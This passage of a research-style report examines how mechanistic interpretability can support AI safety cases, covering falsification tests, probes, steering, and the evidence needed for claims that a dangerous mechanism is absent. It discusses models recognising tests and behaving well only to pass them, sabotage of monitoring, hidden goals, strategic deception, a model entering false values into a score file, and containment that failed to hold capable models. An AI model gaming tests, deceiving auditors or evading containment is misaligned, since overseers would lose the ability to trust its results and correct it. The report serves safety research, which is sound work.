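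Most of MIB's models are ordinary language models, so there is no known correct mechanism to check explanations against. MIB scores circuits mainly by faithfulness and variables by interchange interventions. It can show that one method outperforms another on those measures, but a false explanation that passes an interchange test will also score well.

### Commitments made in advance

Researchers can unintentionally weaken any of these tests by changing the threshold, the metric or the claim after seeing the results. They usually guard against this by committing to all three beforehand.

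The simplest test is to predict how the model will behave on new inputs. Wang and colleagues correctly predicted that repeating the second name would make GPT-2 small make more mistakes. A successful prediction is stronger evidence when the result would be unlikely under rival explanations. If a result has a 90% chance under one explanation and an 80% chance under its rival, observing it multiplies the odds in favour of the first by only 1.125. If it has a 10% chance under the rival, the odds rise ninefold. Many predictions in interpretability, such as that ablating an important component will hurt performance, are almost as likely to hold under rival explanations.

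#### Thresholds that cannot fail

A numerical threshold is stricter than a general prediction, provided that the explanation could miss it. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, set four thresholds for an explanation of a small transformer with 104,000 parameters that tracks nested brackets:

| What must match | Threshold | Result on the original network |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | KL divergence below 0.0001 | Missed, at 1.74 times the threshold |
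| Weights | Squared error below 0.001 | Passed automatically |
| Effects of patching components | Correlation above 0.99 | Passed automatically |
| Effects of removing components | Correlation above 0.99 | Passed automatically |

McCann acknowledges that some of the tests could not have failed. The detailed specification that served as the explanation was derived from the network's own weights, so the weights were bound to match it. To predict the effects of patching, McCann first used attribution patching, and across five networks its predictions had correlations of −0.63 to 0.59 with the measured effects. McCann then switched to integrated gradients, which gave correlations above 0.9995. However, this method's result is mathematically guaranteed to equal the measured effect, apart from rounding, so the test would have passed for any explanation.

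The thresholds became informative when McCann applied the explanation to other networks trained on the same task, where the correlations were 0.52 to 0.69, well short of 0.99. Because the threshold was already fixed, McCann had to treat this as a failure and look for a cause. McCann found that each network represents the same information in a differently rotated set of directions. Fixing a threshold early is useful only if someone also checks that a false explanation would fail to meet it.

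#### A standard for claims about self-explanation

When a language model explains an answer, it might draw on whatever led to the answer or just invent a plausible reason. In September 2026, *What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) proposed a stricter standard of evidence for claims that a model's explanation draws on what led to its answer.

The experiments begin with a cause that the researcher controls, a sentence added to each multiple-choice question saying that an expert chose a particular wrong option. In three models, this sentence raised the rate of choosing that option by 64 to 68 percentage points. The models' explanations mentioned the expert in under 2% of cases for two models and 6.4% for the third. These low rates are not conclusive, because the expert's opinion could influence an explanation without being mentioned in it.

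Three kinds of result might seem to show such an influence, and the standard pairs each with a control that removes the information about which option the expert named.

| Result | Innocent explanation | Control |
|---|---|---|
| A few components carry most of the effect | Those components matter for any text | Similar components chosen at random |
| Copying activations from the answer into the explanation changes it | Any foreign activation would change it | Activations from a run in which the expert named another option |
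| A direction in the activations reveals which option the expert named | The information is there, but the explanation does not use it | A direction fitted in the same way to scrambled labels |

The second control used activations from a run with a different expert opinion. These moved the explanation by 0.189 on the study's scale, compared with 0.194 for activations from the original run. Nearly all of the effect therefore came from inserting activations from another run, regardless of which expert opinion that run contained.

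For the third kind of result, Eftekharizadeh set the criteria for passing before opening the test data. The direction being tested must have a clear effect on the explanation. The control, a direction fitted to scrambled labels, must have an effect that is close to zero on an absolute scale and, even at the upper end of the margin of error, less than half as large as the tested direction's. In Llama-3.2-3B, the result failed because the control produced 61–76% of the tested direction's effect. Many papers would not have run this control, because the tested direction had already predicted the expert's choice very well and had more effect than a random direction of similar geometry.

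The rules for interpreting the outcome are deliberately asymmetric. A failure means only that this experiment did not establish an influence, because the model could use the information in another form or place. The claim requires a pass, but a pass alone is not enough to establish it.

Results from a fourth model, Llama-3.2-1B, show why both precautions matter. In one experiment, removing the direction had a clear effect on the data used to choose the design, but the effect disappeared on the test data. In another, which replaced the direction's value with the value it takes for a different expert opinion, the model passed. Eftekharizadeh then measured how much each intervention had changed the activations and found that the edit to the real direction was about three times as large as the edit to one control and twelve times as large as the edit to the other. This difference could explain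 the larger effect. The study reports both the pass under the original rules and the difference in edit size, and leaves open whether the model's explanation draws on the expert's opinion.

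## What a safety case should require before relying on an explanation

Eftekharizadeh could leave the question open because nobody had to act on the answer, but a company about to release a model has to act. Some developers have begun to set out their reasons in safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. A mechanistic explanation can be part of that evidence, but how much it contributes depends on exactly what the developer claims.

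### How a safety case works

Engineers used safety cases long before AI developers did. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a critique of how AI researchers have adapted the idea, mentions their use in the nuclear industry in 1965 and later in healthcare and high-rise buildings.

Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, divide a safety case into claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "the model cannot carry out this kind of cyberattack". Evidence is a test result or another established fact, and an argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) also includes the scope within which the case holds. Reviewers need one more thing, the grounds for doubt, which are the known ways in which the argument could fail. Here is an invented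 example:

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | This coding assistant does not deliberately insert security flaws into customers' software |
| Scope | This version of the model, used through this product |
| Evidence | Reviewers found no deliberate flaw in 20,000 test tasks |
| Argument | The tasks resemble customers' work and reviewers would notice a flaw, so deliberate flaws must be rare |
| Ground for doubt | The model may recognise a test and behave better than usual |

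Researchers could offer internal evidence as direct support for the claim, such as an account of how the model writes code that rules out sabotage. They could also use it to check whether the model wrote sound code only because it recognized the test. They would look for the part of the activations that represents being tested, suppress it and run the tasks again. If flaws then appeared, the developer could no longer rely on the original result. This check requires far less understanding of the model than a full account of how it writes code.

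The evidence also has to be of the right kind. *Output Type Before Quality* (Priyadershi, Pitale and colleagues, 2026) compares the evidence called for in four vehicle safety documents with the output of popular explanation methods. One of the documents describes a causal chain from a triggering condition to an error. SHAP, the most common method in research on explaining self-driving systems, returns a ranked list of input features, and improving the ranking would not turn it into a causal chain.

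An attribution graph has the right form, because its edges have a direction, but evidence in the right form can still be wrong. When Priyadershi and colleagues compared clean and disturbed versions of 1,996 driving clips, all seven kinds of disturbance, such as fog and darkness, appeared to affect the car's planned path. The causal graph they fitted to the same data connected only three of the seven to the path, though some of the missing effects may be weak.

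### Anthropic's 2024 sketch and the first full report

In 2024 Roger Grosse of Anthropic published three sketches of safety cases for models that might be able to sabotage safety tests and monitoring. *Anthropic three sketches of ASL-4 safety case components* describes one as relying on mechanistic interpretability, one on AI control (safeguards meant to work even against a hostile model) and one on an analysis of the model's incentives. Grosse did not present them as company plans, and he wrote that none of the three "fully succeeds in addressing the sabotage risk".

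In the interpretability sketch, researchers would use dictionary learning to find "features of high concern", such as one for the intent to carry out a harmful plan. If these features fired more than a handful of times in deployment, Anthropic would withdraw the model and go back to a weaker one.

*Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill's Shortform* asks how anyone would find such features. Automated labelling needs passages on which a feature fires, but a feature of high concern must hardly ever fire on ordinary text, or the rule would force Anthropic to withdraw the model. If the feature fires on one response in ten million, a sample of a million responses has only about a 10% chance of containing an example. Researchers could train another model to misbehave and look for the features there, but a model that came to misbehave without such training might represent its plans differently.

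Even if researchers have found the right features, seeing them inactive is reassuring only if the model cannot commit sabotage without activating them. Feature absorption is one reason to doubt that this condition holds, because a general feature for harmful plans could stay inactive whenever a more specific feature had absorbed its direction.

In October 2025 Anthropic released a report that it described as roughly an affirmative case about misalignment risks from its models at the time. The company called such cases "uncharted territory for the field" and knew of no complete example from another developer. It treated the report as a pilot, partly to practise internal and external review.

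In *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, a speaker who had worked on the report said the team originally planned three largely independent arguments. One would have used capability evidence to show that the model could not commit catastrophic sabotage. Another would have used alignment tests, possibly with interpretability, to show that it did not intend to. The team ended up writing the report differently, and the speaker no longer thought the plan very workable.

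### Four kinds of claim

A developer can cite the same finding to support claims that need very different amounts of evidence. The table lists four such claims, from easiest to hardest to support.

| Type of claim | Example |
|---|---|
| Lead for further testing | This direction may track whether the model recognises a test |
| A mechanism is present | The model uses this direction when it decides how to behave |
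| An intervention changed it | Suppressing the direction makes the model behave as it would outside a test |
| No dangerous mechanism exists | Nothing in the model makes it behave worse when it thinks nobody is testing it |

**Leads** need the least evidence, because a false lead wastes only the time spent checking it. A safety case can cite leads to explain a team's choice of tests, but not to support its conclusion.

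Showing that a mechanism is **present** requires interventions with good controls, though one convincing case can be enough. The intervention that changed a model's answer from "Austin" to "Sacramento" showed that the model can use an intermediate step on one prompt, and later failures on other prompts would not change that.

A high detection score may not be enough to establish that a flagged response is deceptive. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) cites an experiment in which linear probes caught 95–99% of strategically deceptive responses and wrongly flagged only 1% of honest ones. If a deployed model deceived its user in one response out of 10,000, a million responses would include 100 deceptive ones. At the rates in the experiment, a probe would catch at least 95 of them but also flag about 10,000 honest responses,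 so only about 1% of its flags would be correct. The flags would show the developer where to look, but someone would still have to establish what the model was doing.

**The effect of an intervention** is harder to establish, because the developer has to show that the behaviour changed for the stated reason. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, discusses an example from Anthropic's pre-release tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misaligned behaviour on existing alignment tests had unexpectedly fallen to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests and chose the most ethical action to pass. Anthropic's researchers subtracted a steering vector, a direction in the activations that they associated with recognising a test, and the rate rose to roughly 8%.

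That is good evidence against taking the 0% at face value, but weaker evidence about how the model behaves in ordinary use. The vector only partly removed the model's awareness of being tested, so the rate without any awareness could be higher. The intervention could also have caused some of the misbehaviour by disturbing the model, and the DeepMind team describes telling such side effects apart from a real change in awareness as a core difficulty. Subtracting random vectors of the same size would help separate the two. If they raised the rate to 7%, little of the increase would be due to reduced awareness of being tested. If they left it at 0%, a side effect of that general kind would be unlikely.

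A developer who claims to have removed a dangerous behaviour also has to test the behaviour, not just the component. For example, when researchers ablated the Name Mover heads in GPT-2 small, other heads compensated.

**Absence** is the claim that people most want a safety case to make, and it is much harder to support than the others.

### Why absence claims need so much evidence

A single counterexample refutes an absence claim, so the evidence has to cover every input the model might receive and every part of the model that could respond to it.

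#### Inputs

Suppose a team draws nine prompts at random from those the model will meet in use, and the explanation holds on all nine. If the explanation fails on a share p of all prompts, the chance of nine successes in a row is (1 − p)⁹. This equals 5% when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/9) ≈ 0.28

Nine successes out of nine are therefore compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of 28%. Stronger guarantees take much larger samples.

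| Random cases, all successful | Highest failure rate still allowed |
|---|---|
| 9 | 28% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

Even the 28% figure doesn't apply to hand-picked cases, because the calculation assumes random selection. If a researcher tried 36 prompts and published only the nine that worked, the failure rate was 75%, but the published results would look the same as nine successes in nine attempts.

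Random samples also say nothing about kinds of input that they leave out. Suppose 299 random tests on ordinary requests all succeed, so the failure rate on such requests is at most 1%. If 1% of real requests are of a kind that the tests never included, such as requests with disguised spelling, the explanation could fail on all of those. The overall failure rate could then be as high as

0.99 × 1% + 0.01 × 100% ≈ 2%

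More tests on ordinary requests would shrink the first term but could not bring the total below 1%. Even this figure is too optimistic against an attacker, who can send only disguised requests.

#### The unexplained remainder

A rare, dangerous mechanism is more likely than a common, harmless one to be missing from an explanation of a model's activations. Researchers train dictionaries to reduce the average error on ordinary text. A mechanism that hardly ever runs on ordinary text contributes almost nothing to that average, so training is unlikely to produce a feature for it. An explanation that covers 90% of the activations would have a 90% chance of including a dangerous mechanism only if the missing 10% were random.

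The remainder's size also does not limit its effect, since a direction with very little variance can determine a model's answers.

#### What a search can establish

A proof that covers every input would be conclusive for the behaviour it defines, but so far such proofs exist only for very small models. For larger models, a team can more realistically state that it searched for dangerous mechanisms with methods of known sensitivity and found none. Researchers can measure that sensitivity by planting mechanisms in other models and counting how many the search finds.

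Suppose that before the search there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden objective, and that the search finds 80% of planted objectives and never raises a false alarm. If it finds nothing, the chance falls to

(0.10 × 0.20) ÷ (0.10 × 0.20 + 0.90) ≈ 2%

This reduction is useful, but it holds only if real objectives are as easy to find as planted ones. If the search would find only 20% of real ones, the chance falls from 10% to about 8%.

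Samuel Marks and colleagues ran the kind of exercise that could supply detection rates. They trained a model to have a hidden goal, and other researchers who did not know the goal tried to uncover it. Seth and Sankarapu report that teams with interpretability tools clearly outperformed a team without access to the data. The difference in data access makes it hard to tell how much the tools contributed. And a few teams working on one planted goal cannot give a reliable detection rate, let alone one for goals that nobody planted.

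### Current practice

Published assessments of Claude models have mostly used interpretability to question reassuring results or to help interpret suspicious ones. Steering Sonnet 4.5 cast doubt on a perfect test score. In the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the Jacobian lens showed "manipulation" while the model typed false values into a score file. Both results gave auditors a reason to look further, though neither could show that a dangerous mechanism was absent.

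OpenAI's recent documents give more weight to containment and monitoring. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (OpenAI, September 2026) proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any training run that uses reinforcement learning on the most advanced models. It calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and acknowledges that they are hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity. Its first guidelines cover technical safeguards, operational practices and the investigation of misalignment incidents.

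OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes a review that a model must pass before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. The main measures are alignment, sandboxing (running models in isolated computing environments), safeguards that block certain actions, and monitoring. OpenAI now monitors every internal use in which a model has tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*.

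A safety case that uses these measures can claim that the safeguards would catch or contain a dangerous mechanism, instead of claiming that the model has none. This requires evidence about the safeguards, including how they hold up against a model that tries to get around them, but not an explanation of how the model works.

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (3 December 2026) describes three main sources of evidence: fixed sets of tests, monitoring during training and deployment, and adversarial auditing, in which auditors try to provoke bad behaviour. It also discusses the problem that models may recognise tests, which steering exposed in Sonnet 4.5. Internal evidence could help with this problem even in a safety case that otherwise relies on behaviour.

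#### Access for outside evaluators

An outside evaluator can check a mechanistic claim only with access to the model's internals. When METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's 2025 pilot report, the existing material it received included:

- the unredacted report
- a draft internal review by Anthropic's own stress-testing team
- sample data from earlier alignment assessments
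- the evidence behind a decision that Claude Opus 4 had not crossed a threshold for autonomy

These documents and data let a reviewer check the reasoning. To repeat an activation-patching experiment, the reviewer would also need to run the model and change its activations.

Seth and Sankarapu call the shortfall an "audit gap", the difference between the access that a law or guideline assumes and the access that independent evaluators can get. All seven of the laws and guidelines they examined most closely had this gap for at least one claim. The ratings involve judgement, since the texts rarely state what access they assume.

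In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would assess its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. They work in a secure environment, under rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. Goodfire specialises in interpretability, so if its researchers can run their own experiments on the models and publish the failures as well as the successes, they could provide the replication that mechanistic claims have mostly lacked.

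### What European law asks for

The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to file technical documentation, and it gives some people affected by automated decisions a right to an explanation. Mahale quotes three provisions from the consolidated text of July 2026, which includes the amendments from Regulation 2026/1744.

| Provision | Wording |
|---|---|
| Annex IV, point 2(b) | The documentation must give "the general logic of the AI system and of the algorithms" |
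| Annex IV, point 2(e) | It must assess "the technical measures needed to facilitate the interpretation of the outputs" |
| Article 86(1) | People are entitled to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the decision's main elements |

None of the quoted wording requires a circuit, although Mahale calls mechanistic interpretability the obvious source for this content. A provider could plausibly describe a system's general logic by explaining its design, its inputs and what its developers trained it to do. Point 2(e) concerns tools that help people interpret outputs. Article 86 concerns the part a system played in a decision, such as whether a bank clerk could overrule its score, which a rejected loan applicant could not learn from a list of attention heads.

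Another provision, in Article 14, says human overseers should be able to "correctly interpret" a system's output. Seth and Sankarapu point out that the Act sets no threshold for how accurate the interpretation must be, so a provider could technically comply by providing a saliency map, which may reveal little about the mechanism.

The law therefore does not require a mechanistic explanation or set a standard for judging one. But a provider that files one is making a factual claim. One way to check the claim's stability would be Mahale's filability criterion, which measures how often defensible analyses lead to the same statement.

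### Three views of what mechanistic evidence is for

#### Necessary for claims of absence

Seth and Sankarapu argue that behavioural tests, however well designed, cannot establish the absence of a hidden objective. A model that hides an objective during testing produces the same results as a model with no hidden objective. They accept behavioural evidence for many other claims, including limits on bias and the presence of a capability. For claims about hidden objectives and deception, they consider internal evidence necessary, but they do not think interpretability is mature enough to support those claims by itself.

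Some evidence suggests that a model's internals can reveal information that its outputs do not. In one study, probes showed that a reasoning model's internal tendency to refuse a request dropped sharply partway through its reasoning, before it began its answer. One proposal is that evaluators who already get early access to models should also be able to use three kinds of internal evidence: linear probes, activation patching, and comparisons of a model before and after training.

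Internal evidence, like behaviour, can fail to distinguish a model with a hidden objective from one without it. If the objective works through the part of the computation that the explanation leaves out, both models can produce the same readable features and probe scores. Internal evidence narrows down where such an objective could be, but so far it cannot rule out every possibility.

A more fundamental reply is that a safety case may not need to establish absence if safeguards would contain even a hostile model. That works only while the safeguards are stronger than the model. According to EconoTimes, a July 2026 incident involving Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, showed that isolated environments alone could not contain OpenAI's most capable models. The weaker containment becomes, the more a developer needs to know what the model would do if it got out, so Seth and Sankarapu's argument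 is likely to matter more as models improve.

#### One layer among several

Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, told interviewer Robert Wiblin in 2025 that the field's most ambitious vision was probably dead. *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds* quotes him as saying he did not see "a realistic world" in which people understand models well enough to give robust guarantees. He still considers interpretability useful as one of several safety measures.

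*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a large review by Barez, Wu and colleagues (November 2026), similarly describes mechanistic interpretability as one methodology among many and discusses how to combine it with behavioural tests. The review counts false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among the risks of mechanistic interpretability.

Several layers of checks give much better protection than one only if they fail for different reasons. Suppose three checks each miss 10% of dangerous models. If their failures are independent, only 0.1% of dangerous models get past all three. If the same 10% get past every check because of one ability, such as recognising tests, the second and third checks add nothing. Anthropic abandoned a plan for three independent arguments in its pilot, which is a reason for caution about assuming independence.

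A safety case can still rely on layers despite this objection, but the developer should name the things that could defeat several layers at once and show that at least one layer would survive each of them. An internal check can be worth including even if it is less accurate than a behavioural one, because it may still work when the behavioural one fails. Steering, for example, revealed a problem in Sonnet 4.5 where the behavioural tests had stopped working.

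#### Judged by results on real tasks

DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* proposes judging interpretability by whether it helps with concrete problems. It recommends that researchers pick a task with clear feedback, such as uncovering a goal that someone planted in a model, and try the simplest methods first. Complicated methods have to beat prompting, probing, steering or reading the model's written reasoning.

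The team came to this view through its work with sparse autoencoders. In 2024 the researchers found designs that reconstructed activations more accurately, but they could not say how low the error had to be for an autoencoder to be useful. They learned more from practical tasks. They had predicted that classifiers built from a few readable features would work better on unfamiliar data than ordinary probes, but this was mostly false. In the Sonnet 4.5 case, no method, including autoencoders, did better than a steering vector made from a single pair of contrasting prompts. The team still finds autoencoders useful for discovering things nobody thought to look for.

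*The pragmatic interpretability trap* replies that this standard discourages research aimed at understanding. Studying a model's internals takes extra work, but the standard compares researchers who do it with people who skip that work by treating the model as a black box. The standard therefore selects for research that beats the baseline, whether or not it explains the model.

The greater problem for a safety case is that success on a task is evidence only about similar tasks. The DeepMind team's own example is a lie detector that responds only to explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now". It could do very well on a benchmark and still fail on strategic deception. The pragmatic standard works well for leads and interventions, where someone can check the result. It helps less with claims that a mechanism is absent, because nobody can directly score a search for hidden mechanisms without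 knowing which ones a real model has.

### Requirements for each type of claim

The table lists what a reviewer could reasonably ask for before accepting each type of claim. The last column shows whether each requirement comes from published work or is inferred from the experiments and calculations above. Where a source gives only the general requirement, the details for each claim are also inferred.

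| Requirement | Lead | Presence | Effect of an intervention | Absence | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Name the prompt | List the inputs and how the team chose them | Use the same inputs before and after | Cover every relevant input, including hostile ones | *Safety cases for frontier AI* |
| Remainder | Optional | Report its size on these inputs | Check whether it can restore the behaviour | Search it or limit its possible effect | Inferred |
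| Alternatives | Optional | Rule out rival mechanisms | Rule out side effects and other routes | Rule out every route to the behaviour | Méloux and colleagues |
| Null results | Count the leads that failed | Report failed cases and null models | Try random changes of equal size | Report how many planted mechanisms the search missed | Méloux and colleagues; the planted test is inferred |
| Replication | Optional | A second team supports the same claim | A second team gets the same effect | A second team searches with its own methods | Seth and Sankarapu; Mahale |
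| Simpler methods | Optional | Compare with a probe | Compare with prompting or retraining | Compare with behavioural tests | *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* |
| Model updates | Look again | Repeat the main experiment | Repeat before each release | Repeat the whole search | Problem from Lee and colleagues; rule inferred |

A safety case should require a second team to replicate the explanation. Seth and Sankarapu call a safety claim "fragile" if an independent party cannot reproducibly check it, even if the claim is true. Mahale likewise argues that a filed explanation is worth something only if a second analyst would file a compatible one. The second team should choose its own methods where it can, because two teams using the same software could reproduce the same error, such as an overlap between circuits that comes only from how the program breaks ties.

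Comparing an explanation with simpler methods serves a different purpose for presence claims than for other claims. If a probe detects deception as well as an elaborate circuit does, a developer who only needs a detector should use the probe. The probe's success does not make the circuit wrong, but a developer who claims to know how the deception works still needs evidence about the mechanism.

Lee and colleagues point out that traditional safety cases assume a system that stays fixed after approval, while many AI applications depend on models that another company can change without notice. A claim that a mechanism is present may still hold after an update, and checking it by repeating a few decisive interventions takes little work. A claim that a mechanism is absent is harder to recheck, because further training could create a new mechanism anywhere in the model without changing the known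 ones.

The developer of the invented coding assistant could meet most of these requirements with a modest claim. Suppose its researchers find a direction that tracks whether the model recognises a test. They suppress it on 3,000 randomly chosen tasks and see no deliberate flaw, and a second team gets the same result with its own prompts. The researchers also train 20 other models to insert flaws only when those models do not recognise a test, and suppressing the corresponding direction exposes 16 of them. The developer could then write that the good test results probably do not depend on this form of test recognition, that the method missed four of the 20 planted cases, and that the result applies to this version of the model. This evidence would not support a claim that the model has no tendency to sabotage its customers' code.
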